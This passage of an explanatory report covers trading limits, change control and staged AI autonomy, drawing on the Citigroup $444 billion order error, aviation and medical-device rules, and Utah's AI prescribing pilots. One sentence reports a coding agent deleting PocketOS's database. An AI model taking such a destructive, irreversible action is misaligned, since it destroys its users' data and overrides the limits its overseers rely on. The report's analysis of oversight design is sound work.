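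Price-based pauses are a poor substitute for a firm's own cap. The SEC linked Knight's trading to price moves of more than 5% in 75 of the 154 stocks involved, so a pause triggered by a 5% move could have left about half of them trading. A firm can lose a lot of money by steadily buying shares it doesn't want, even if their prices hardly change.

### Citigroup's $444 billion order

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units of a share index instead of the box for their value in dollars. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) describes the error and the resulting order.

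The trader checked a field that normally showed the value of the order. A data feed was down, so the software used −1 as the unit price and displayed −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, this was the number the trader expected.

A box then appeared with 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. According to the PRA, 65 were hard blocks, and the rest were soft blocks, which a trader could override. The trader dismissed all of the soft blocks with one click without reading the full list. The next box correctly gave the remaining total as about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

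| What happened to the order | Stocks | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Trader entered it by mistake | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard blocks stopped part of it | 58 | $248 billion |
| Trading system rejected more because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
| Other controls suspended more after selling began | 242 | $163 billion |
| The rest stayed active until the trader cancelled it | 42 | $24.6 billion |

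Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares in about 14 minutes, 24 times the intended amount. This was only a small part of the total order because the program was spreading the sales over the day. A broad index of European shares briefly fell by just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The hard blocks stopped 56% of the mistaken order, while the 646 soft warnings stopped none of it. Soft warnings may have caught mistakes on other days without regulators hearing about them. But Citigroup had reason to doubt the warnings. After a smaller error in November 2020, a trader had said that the same warning box appeared frequently because of problems with data and price limits. That August, internal auditors had found that nobody was monitoring how often traders overrode the warnings. People learn to click through warnings that rarely matter, as they do with permission prompts for AI agents.

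The hard blocks had a different weakness. They checked each stock separately against a $2 billion limit, so orders in 349 stocks could total nearly $700 billion without being blocked. Citigroup's New York desk had had a hard block on the total since 2013, set at $4 billion by 2022, but the London desk had none. The FCA concluded that such a block would have prevented the incident. London had a soft block on totals above $100 million, but without the data feed its warning could not show the total. When a limit cannot calculate the value it checks, it should stop the order rather than leave the decision to someone who has even less information.

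Human monitoring did not make up for the missing block. The team that normally watched these orders was on leave, and its stand-ins did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. They were calling other trading desks to find out why the market had fallen. A second team emailed them about the problem 20 minutes after the trader had found and cancelled the order.

The trading program did what Citigroup expected, so this was human error more than a machine exceeding its intended autonomy. The missing limit would have mattered just as much if a faulty program had created the order. The two regulators fined Citigroup a total of £61.6 million. Citigroup settled, and within two weeks it had added a $4 billion hard block on the total and cut the limit per stock to $250 million. The PRA acknowledged that the firm had fixed a significant majority of the weaknesses its own auditors and risk staff had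 reported between 2018 and 2022.

### What regulators have found since

The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined 10 firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate controls that checked orders before they reached the market. Many ran these controls on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. But some firms had not clearly assigned responsibility for the controls, and some compliance staff did not understand them well. The FCA asked two firms for formal assurances of improvement (*Information on algorithmic trading controls*, 2025).

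This is encouraging, but the FCA based much of its review on the firms' own assessments, and 10 specialist firms may not represent large banks like Citigroup. *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* (Jakubowski, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA warned wholesale banks to strengthen their controls after failures had led to unintended trading positions and undetected gaps in monitoring.

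ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, gave firms further guidance in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), which draws on national regulators' 2024 review of controls. According to the law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, the guidance treats hard blocks as mandatory and strongly recommends soft blocks. The guidance is not binding, but RTS 6 already requires firms to block certain orders automatically.

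### When stopping is dangerous

Stopping is safe only if the system has a safe state to stop in. MCAS can shut itself off in flight because the aircraft still flies without it, but shutting down all the flight controls would be disastrous. In a chemical plant, closing a feed valve may make an overheating vessel safer, but stopping its cooling pump would make it more dangerous.

Trading can usually stop more safely, but a firm that halts still holds the shares it has bought, and their price may fall before it can sell them. If many firms halt at once, as in the Flash Crash, the remaining sellers may find almost no buyers. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to be able to shut down a program without disrupting the market, and to have another way of managing the program's outstanding orders and positions.

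A limit can also leave an action half done when it is safe only as a whole. In May 2018 a Citigroup client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from another bank, which required matching orders to buy and sell at the same closing price. An exchange limit rejected both orders because they were too large. Staff saw the rejected purchase, split it in two and bought 2 million shares before the market closed, but they did not see the rejected sale until later. The unmatched purchase pushed up the share price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

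A stop is still worth including despite these problems, but it has to be designed carefully. A limit can prevent a system from increasing a danger while still letting it reduce one. Matrix Executions (2022), a US broker, describes a daily cap that, once a client reaches it, rejects any order that would increase the client's total. A firm could similarly block trades that enlarge its positions but allow those that shrink them. Where no stop is safe, as with an aircraft's main flight controls, designers have to rely on backup systems and limits on the size of each command.

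Even a well-designed cap on cumulative harm helps little if the first action does most of the damage, as when a coding agent deleted PocketOS's database. To be useful there, an outside limit would have had to block the deletion itself.

### False stops and workarounds

A limit that often stops legitimate work gives people a reason to get around it. Suppose a trading firm's largest position on an ordinary day is normally distributed, with a mean of $100 million and a standard deviation of $25 million. A $150 million cap would stop legitimate trading about six times a year, and a $200 million cap about once in 125 years. In an accident like Knight's, the lower cap would save only about $3.5 million more, because the positions would take 20 seconds to grow from $150 million to $200 million.

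Real trading has more extreme days than a normal distribution predicts, so false stops would be more common than this, especially in turbulent markets. Still, a limit on a fast automated system does not have to be tight, because a runaway program soon goes far beyond anything the firm would normally do. A loose limit may completely miss slower or smaller errors, which are harder to distinguish from ordinary work.

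People sometimes have a good reason to exceed a limit. RTS 6 lets a firm submit an order that its controls have blocked, but only temporarily, in exceptional circumstances and for a specific trade. Risk management staff must verify the request, and a designated person must authorise it. At Citigroup, by contrast, the person who had made the mistake could override hundreds of warnings without anyone else's approval.

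### Limits that rise over time

Firms may also raise a limit until it no longer offers much protection. One of Citigroup's controls suspended trading in a stock if its price had moved by a set percentage since the order arrived. Staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic was causing unusually large price movements. That was reasonable, but nobody reviewed the new threshold for more than two years. It was still 15% on the day of the mistaken $444 billion order. The control suspended only eight of the 284 orders that reached the trading program that day. The FCA found that a 5% threshold would have stopped more of them. Citigroup restored the 5% threshold four days after the mistaken order.

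Elsewhere at Citigroup, traders changed a limit on the size of automated price quotes about 985 times between January 2020 and February 2021 without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. Only 31 of those changes were increases, so this is much better evidence of weak control over the limit than of a steady increase in risk.

Small increases can still add up. If a firm raised its cap by 25% after each false stop, a $200 million cap would reach about $1.2 billion after eight increases. An accident like Knight's would then cost about $82 million instead of $14 million. That is still far less than the $460 million Knight lost, so even a much higher cap can be worth having.

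RTS 6 requires firms to review their trading systems every year, but they can still miss a limit that has become too loose. When Citigroup reviewed its limits in 2021, it did not notice that it had recorded one of them incorrectly. Making every temporary increase in a limit expire automatically would be more reliable. Citigroup's price threshold would then have returned to 5% unless someone had argued for keeping it at 15%.

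## Requiring new approval when a system's role changes

Citigroup left a price threshold at three times its old level for more than two years because nobody had to approve it again. Change control is meant to prevent this by requiring people to review and approve a modification before anyone uses it. Someone describes the proposed change, and someone else works out which hazards it could affect. A person with the authority to refuse the change then decides whether to approve it, and staff update the instructions and training before it takes effect.

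Large plants and aircraft manufacturers make too many changes to treat each one as a new design, and doing so would delay even the repairs that keep equipment safe. Every set of rules therefore needs a threshold for new approval. Someone, often an employee of the company that wants the change, has to judge whether it exceeds that threshold before doing the full analysis that would show how much the change matters.

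### Five thresholds

US rules generally require a modified aircraft to meet current safety standards unless the FAA considers the change not significant. A change is significant if, for example, the assumptions behind the original certification no longer hold. After the 737 MAX crashes, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020, which mainly changed what manufacturers must tell the FAA. They must now describe any system on an airliner that can move the flight controls or change the flight path without a command from the crew, including the ways it can fail. They must also report later changes that would materially alter the description, and the flight manual must cover the system.

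The FAA must also check at several points during certification whether a system has become novel or unusual. MCAS would have been a good candidate for such a check, because Boeing made it much stronger partway through. The FAA can no longer delegate review of a critical system's safety assessment until it has validated the assessment's assumptions about human behaviour, such as how quickly a pilot will react.

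Chemical plants have a much lower threshold. IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in process plants, requires an analysis of any change to such a system other than a like-for-like replacement. If the change affects safety, engineers must redo the design work from the earliest affected stage. A plant may keep running with a safety device bypassed only if a hazard analysis has shown that other measures provide enough protection in the meantime. Bayer's analysis had assumed that nobody would bypass the interlocks, so it could not have met this requirement.

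The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, when someone makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk AI system. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. If a system continues to learn in use, changes that its provider described beforehand do not count as substantial.

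The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more detailed version of this idea. Ordinarily, the maker of a medical device needs new clearance for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan lists future changes, sets out how the maker will test each one, and assesses the risks. The maker can make those changes without returning to the FDA. A plan for an AI-controlled version of the hospital pump might allow the maker to retrain its software on new patients' data, provided that the new version predicts blood pressure at least as well as the old one on a fixed set of tests, but it would not allow the maker to remove the nurse's confirmation.

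Defense Department Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. A variant of an approved weapon needs another review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ enough to change it fundamentally. A variant with the same software might need a new review, for example, if it will operate over a city instead of the open sea. But the directive exempts some human-supervised defensive weapons, including those that protect bases against fast or massed attacks. The Patriot missile system would probably be exempt, although its two friendly-fire shootdowns in 2003 are among the clearest examples of failed supervision.

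| Rules | Who decides whether a change needs new approval | Evidence required | Whether changes in use count | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aircraft certification | The FAA, relying heavily on what the manufacturer discloses | Design details, failure modes, safety assessments and tests | Mostly under separate rules for airlines | The reform law dates from December 2020 |
| IEC 61511 | The company that runs the plant | Analysis of the change, then repeated design work where safety is affected | Yes, including bypasses | A voluntary standard; its second edition dates from 2016 |
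| EU AI Act | Usually the provider | A new conformity assessment | Yes, if the intended purpose changes | Postponed with the other high-risk rules to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| FDA change plans | The manufacturer, within a plan that the FDA has approved | Test results that meet the plan's criteria | A major change of use needs a new submission | Available by law since December 2022 |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior Pentagon officials | Testing in realistic conditions and legal review | Yes, if missions, surroundings or targets change | Revised in January 2023; its definitions were still in dispute in July 2026 |

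The dispute over the directive's definitions matters because those definitions determine which weapons get a senior review. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that the Pentagon's push to put AI into weapons has exposed disagreement about what "autonomous weapons" means. Semi-autonomous weapons are generally exempt from the review, so calling a weapon semi-autonomous can exempt it before anyone examines whether it needs one.

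### Changes that nobody decides to make

A rule about modifications works best when somebody proposes the modification. If nurses gradually stop reading the pump's screen before they press the button, nobody fills in a change request. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that an AI agent's behaviour can also shift as the agent interacts with its surroundings, even though its user has not changed the goal. They contrast this with self-driving vehicles and other physical systems, which regulators tend to test and certify before use.

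The company using an AI system may also not know that someone else has changed it. According to Reed and colleagues, developers know their models' limitations but not how customers will use the models, while users know the job but may never hear about the limitations. A hospital could keep its procedures unchanged and still receive a pump whose AI supplier had replaced the underlying model. The hospital would have no reason to ask for a review unless its contract required the supplier to tell it about the change.

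IEC 61511 handles this problem better than the other rules. It requires plants to check whether their safety systems have to act more often than the designers assumed, and to reassess periodically whether people operate and maintain them as the design requires. A similar rule for the pump could require a review whenever the typical time to confirm a dose fell below 10 seconds, even if no one had changed the machine.

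### Splitting and relabelling

Any threshold gives companies a reason to keep their changes below it. A company can split one large change into several small ones or describe a new function as part of an old one, as Boeing did with MCAS. A system's role can also change gradually, without any dishonesty, through steps that each stay below the threshold.

The usual reply is that reviewers should compare every change with the original approved design, the baseline, rather than with the version just before it. Some rules already require something like this. When the FAA decides whether a change to an aircraft is significant, it must also consider earlier relevant changes. The FDA advises device makers to compare a modified device with the version the agency last cleared, even if they have sold several versions since. If a maker wants a new device cleared because it is equivalent to an existing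 one, it must compare the new device with the existing one as it was before any changes made under a predetermined plan.

Baseline comparison has to cover the whole system, because changes can be small separately and large together. Suppose the pump's rules require review only for increases of more than 25% over the approved design. The maker raises the largest dose change by 20%, an update lets the pump make changes 20% more often, and the ward leaves 20% more time between checks. If the sensor fails, the amount of unwanted drug that the pump can add before a nurse arrives depends on all three numbers multiplied together:

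1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.73

The possible harm has grown by 73%, but none of the three changes needed a review, even when each was compared with the original figure. A better threshold would apply to the total amount of unwanted drug.

Relabelling calls for a different remedy. The FAA already had to consider earlier changes when it certified the MAX, but comparing a system with its earlier versions cannot reveal a function that the paperwork describes wrongly. The 2020 law partly avoids this problem by basing disclosure on what a system does. Manufacturers must disclose software that can change the flight path without a command from the crew, regardless of its name or origin.

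A thorough comparison shows how far a system has moved from its baseline, but not whether the baseline is still good enough. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and safety standards have changed a great deal since. A baseline also becomes awkward to use after many approved changes. It seems reasonable to replace it only after a review of the whole system. If a review of the latest modification were enough, a company could move the baseline one small step at a time.

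### What review costs

Some changes make a system safer, and people can be hurt while such a change awaits approval. Suppose a software update for the pump would prevent two serious injuries a month, and a full review would take six months. Twelve preventable injuries would occur during the review. If one such update in 20 contained a hidden fault that would injure 100 people before anyone corrected it, releasing updates without review would cause an average of five injuries per update. That is fewer than 12, so the review would do more harm than good even if it caught every fault. If the hidden fault would injure 400 people, the average would rise to 20 and the same review would be worthwhile.

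These numbers are invented, and real ones are hard to get because nobody knows beforehand how often an update will contain a serious fault. But they suggest that the length of a review should depend on how much damage a mistake could do, not just on how much of the system has changed.

A review can also discourage a company from making an improvement. Under the AI Act, most high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply will be covered only if their design changes significantly. This spares companies from reassessing everything at once, but it also gives the owner of an old system a reason to avoid significant design changes, even ones that would make it safer.

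Regulators can protect the public without rushing a change. Boeing was still working on its software fix for MCAS when the second MAX crashed, more than four months after the first. Releasing an unfinished fix would have been risky, but regulators could have grounded the aircraft until the fix was ready. Other changes could go to a few sites first, under a provisional approval that expires unless renewed. A change that only takes authority away from a system will often deserve a faster review, but it still needs one because a plant may depend on the function it removes.

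### Utah's staged approval

Companies sometimes plan from the start to give a system more independence, and a regulator can approve the steps in advance. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI diagnoses mild to moderate acne and prescribes treatment. A patient answers a questionnaire and scans their face, and the app produces a treatment plan in 10 to 15 minutes. The state has waived some licensing rules for the pilot.

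The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe three stages, and Leib (2026), in *Utah medical company announces ‘AI-powered prescriptions’*, gives Nolla's account of their size and length:

| Stage | Patients | What physicians do | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it goes out | Four weeks |
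| 2 | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | Eight weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | Physicians review a monthly sample of at least 10%, plus every case with a side effect or an escalation to a person | None stated |

To advance, Nolla needs 95% agreement between the AI and the physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval. The state also requires that the AI has not missed any "hard stops", which are rules that block it from treating certain patients, including children, pregnant women and people with severe acne. The AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin.

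This arrangement applies change control to the AI's autonomy. The AI could run the same software throughout, but in the second stage it takes over a decision that two physicians used to make. The state and the company agreed on the stages beforehand, so the AI does not exceed its intended autonomy by moving through them. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) also sets fairly clear limits. The waiver covers only what Nolla's written proposal describes, and every party must sign any amendment.

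There is already pressure to widen the system's role. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* quotes the company's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, who hopes to include patients from the age of 13 and sees promise in treating urinary infections and flu. There is nothing wrong with wanting this, but each addition would need its own evidence, because a good record of treating acne in adults would be little indication of how well the system treats flu.

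An earlier Utah pilot uses AI from a company called Doctronic to renew existing prescriptions. Doctronic could originally advance to the second stage after 250 prescriptions in total, but the state later required 250 for each group of medicines. If one group made up 4% of renewals, the old rule would have let the AI renew those medicines without prior approval after only about 10 cases. By the exact version of the rule of three, 10 cases without an error are compatible with an error rate as high as 26%, compared with 1.2% for 250 cases without an error.

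On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter recommending that the state immediately suspend the Doctronic pilot pending further discussion. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused the next day in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), saying that a physician was still approving every renewal. That was a good answer about the pilot's first stage, but the board also worried that the AI would eventually renew prescriptions without enough supervision. The response did less to address this worry, since the later stages were designed to allow renewals with less supervision. The board only advises the state, so it could not block the pilot. It has since set up a working group that reviews proposals with the AI office.

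### What 100 cases would establish

If Nolla's first 100 patients all received suitable prescriptions, the upper bound on the AI's error rate would be about 3%, by the rule of three (3/n). An error rate that high may be acceptable for a cream that irritates the skin, but it would be alarming for a drug that can kill.

The pilot's 95% target, however, allows physicians to disagree with the AI in up to five of 100 cases. An AI that physicians would disagree with 8% of the time in the long run has about an 18% chance of meeting that target in any 100 cases. The physicians' judgement is also an imperfect standard. Two of them review each prescription independently, which helps, but if they see the AI's recommendation first, they may accept a treatment they would not have chosen. Asking them to write down their own choice beforehand would make agreement more meaningful.

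Rare harm is even harder to rule out. If the AI caused a serious adverse event in one patient in 1,000, there would be a 90% chance of seeing no such event in 100 patients, and a 61% chance of seeing none in 500. Some harm may also take longer to appear than the first stage's four-week minimum.

Fewer patients test the rule about hard stops than it seems, because a patient who is neither pregnant nor under 18, and who has only mild acne, gives the AI no reason to stop. If five of the first 100 patients should trigger a hard stop and the AI catches all five, it could still be missing up to 45% of such patients. The state says it requires no missed hard stops "across hundreds of cases", but 100 patients would provide that many cases only if many of them had several prescriptions. Fadul says Nolla tested over 10,000 cases before the launch. Those tests could include plenty of hard stops, but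 they cannot show how often real patients will take a blurred photograph or leave a pregnancy off the questionnaire.

This evidence also applies only to the version of the AI that produced it. If Nolla replaced the model after 90 patients, only the next 10 would provide evidence about the new version.

### When to return to closer supervision

Under Utah's rules, companies must report a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach within 24 hours. The AI must then stop issuing prescriptions by itself, and physicians go back to approving all of them. This arrangement is sensible because supervision returns immediately, while a company must wait for written approval before giving its system more independence.

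But a serious injury is a late warning, and the monthly samples could give an earlier one if the state decided in advance how many disagreements were too many. Suppose Nolla eventually issues 1,000 prescriptions a month, so physicians review 100 of them, and 10 disagreements in a sample would bring back full review.

| Long-run rate of disagreement | Chance that one month's sample brings back full review |
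|---|---|
| 5% | 3% |
| 10% | 55% |
| 15% | 94% |

An AI that just meets the 95% target would trigger a false alarm about once every three years. If its disagreement rate rose to 15%, physicians would almost certainly find out within a month. With only 100 prescriptions a month, however, a 10% sample would contain 10 cases, and gathering the same information would take most of a year. Requiring a minimum number of cases would therefore be safer than requiring a percentage alone.

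Some events should bring back closer supervision even if nobody has found an error. A new model, a new medicine or a different group of patients makes the earlier record less relevant. Evidence that the reviewers have stopped looking closely, such as their failure to notice wrong prescriptions that the state planted in the sample, also weakens that record.

Nolla also has to keep enough physicians available to take the work back. Approving 1,000 prescriptions a month at five minutes each would take about 83 hours of physician time, or 167 hours if two physicians had to approve each one. If the company no longer had those physicians, it would have to turn patients away until it found them, and would be under pressure to argue that the alarm was false.
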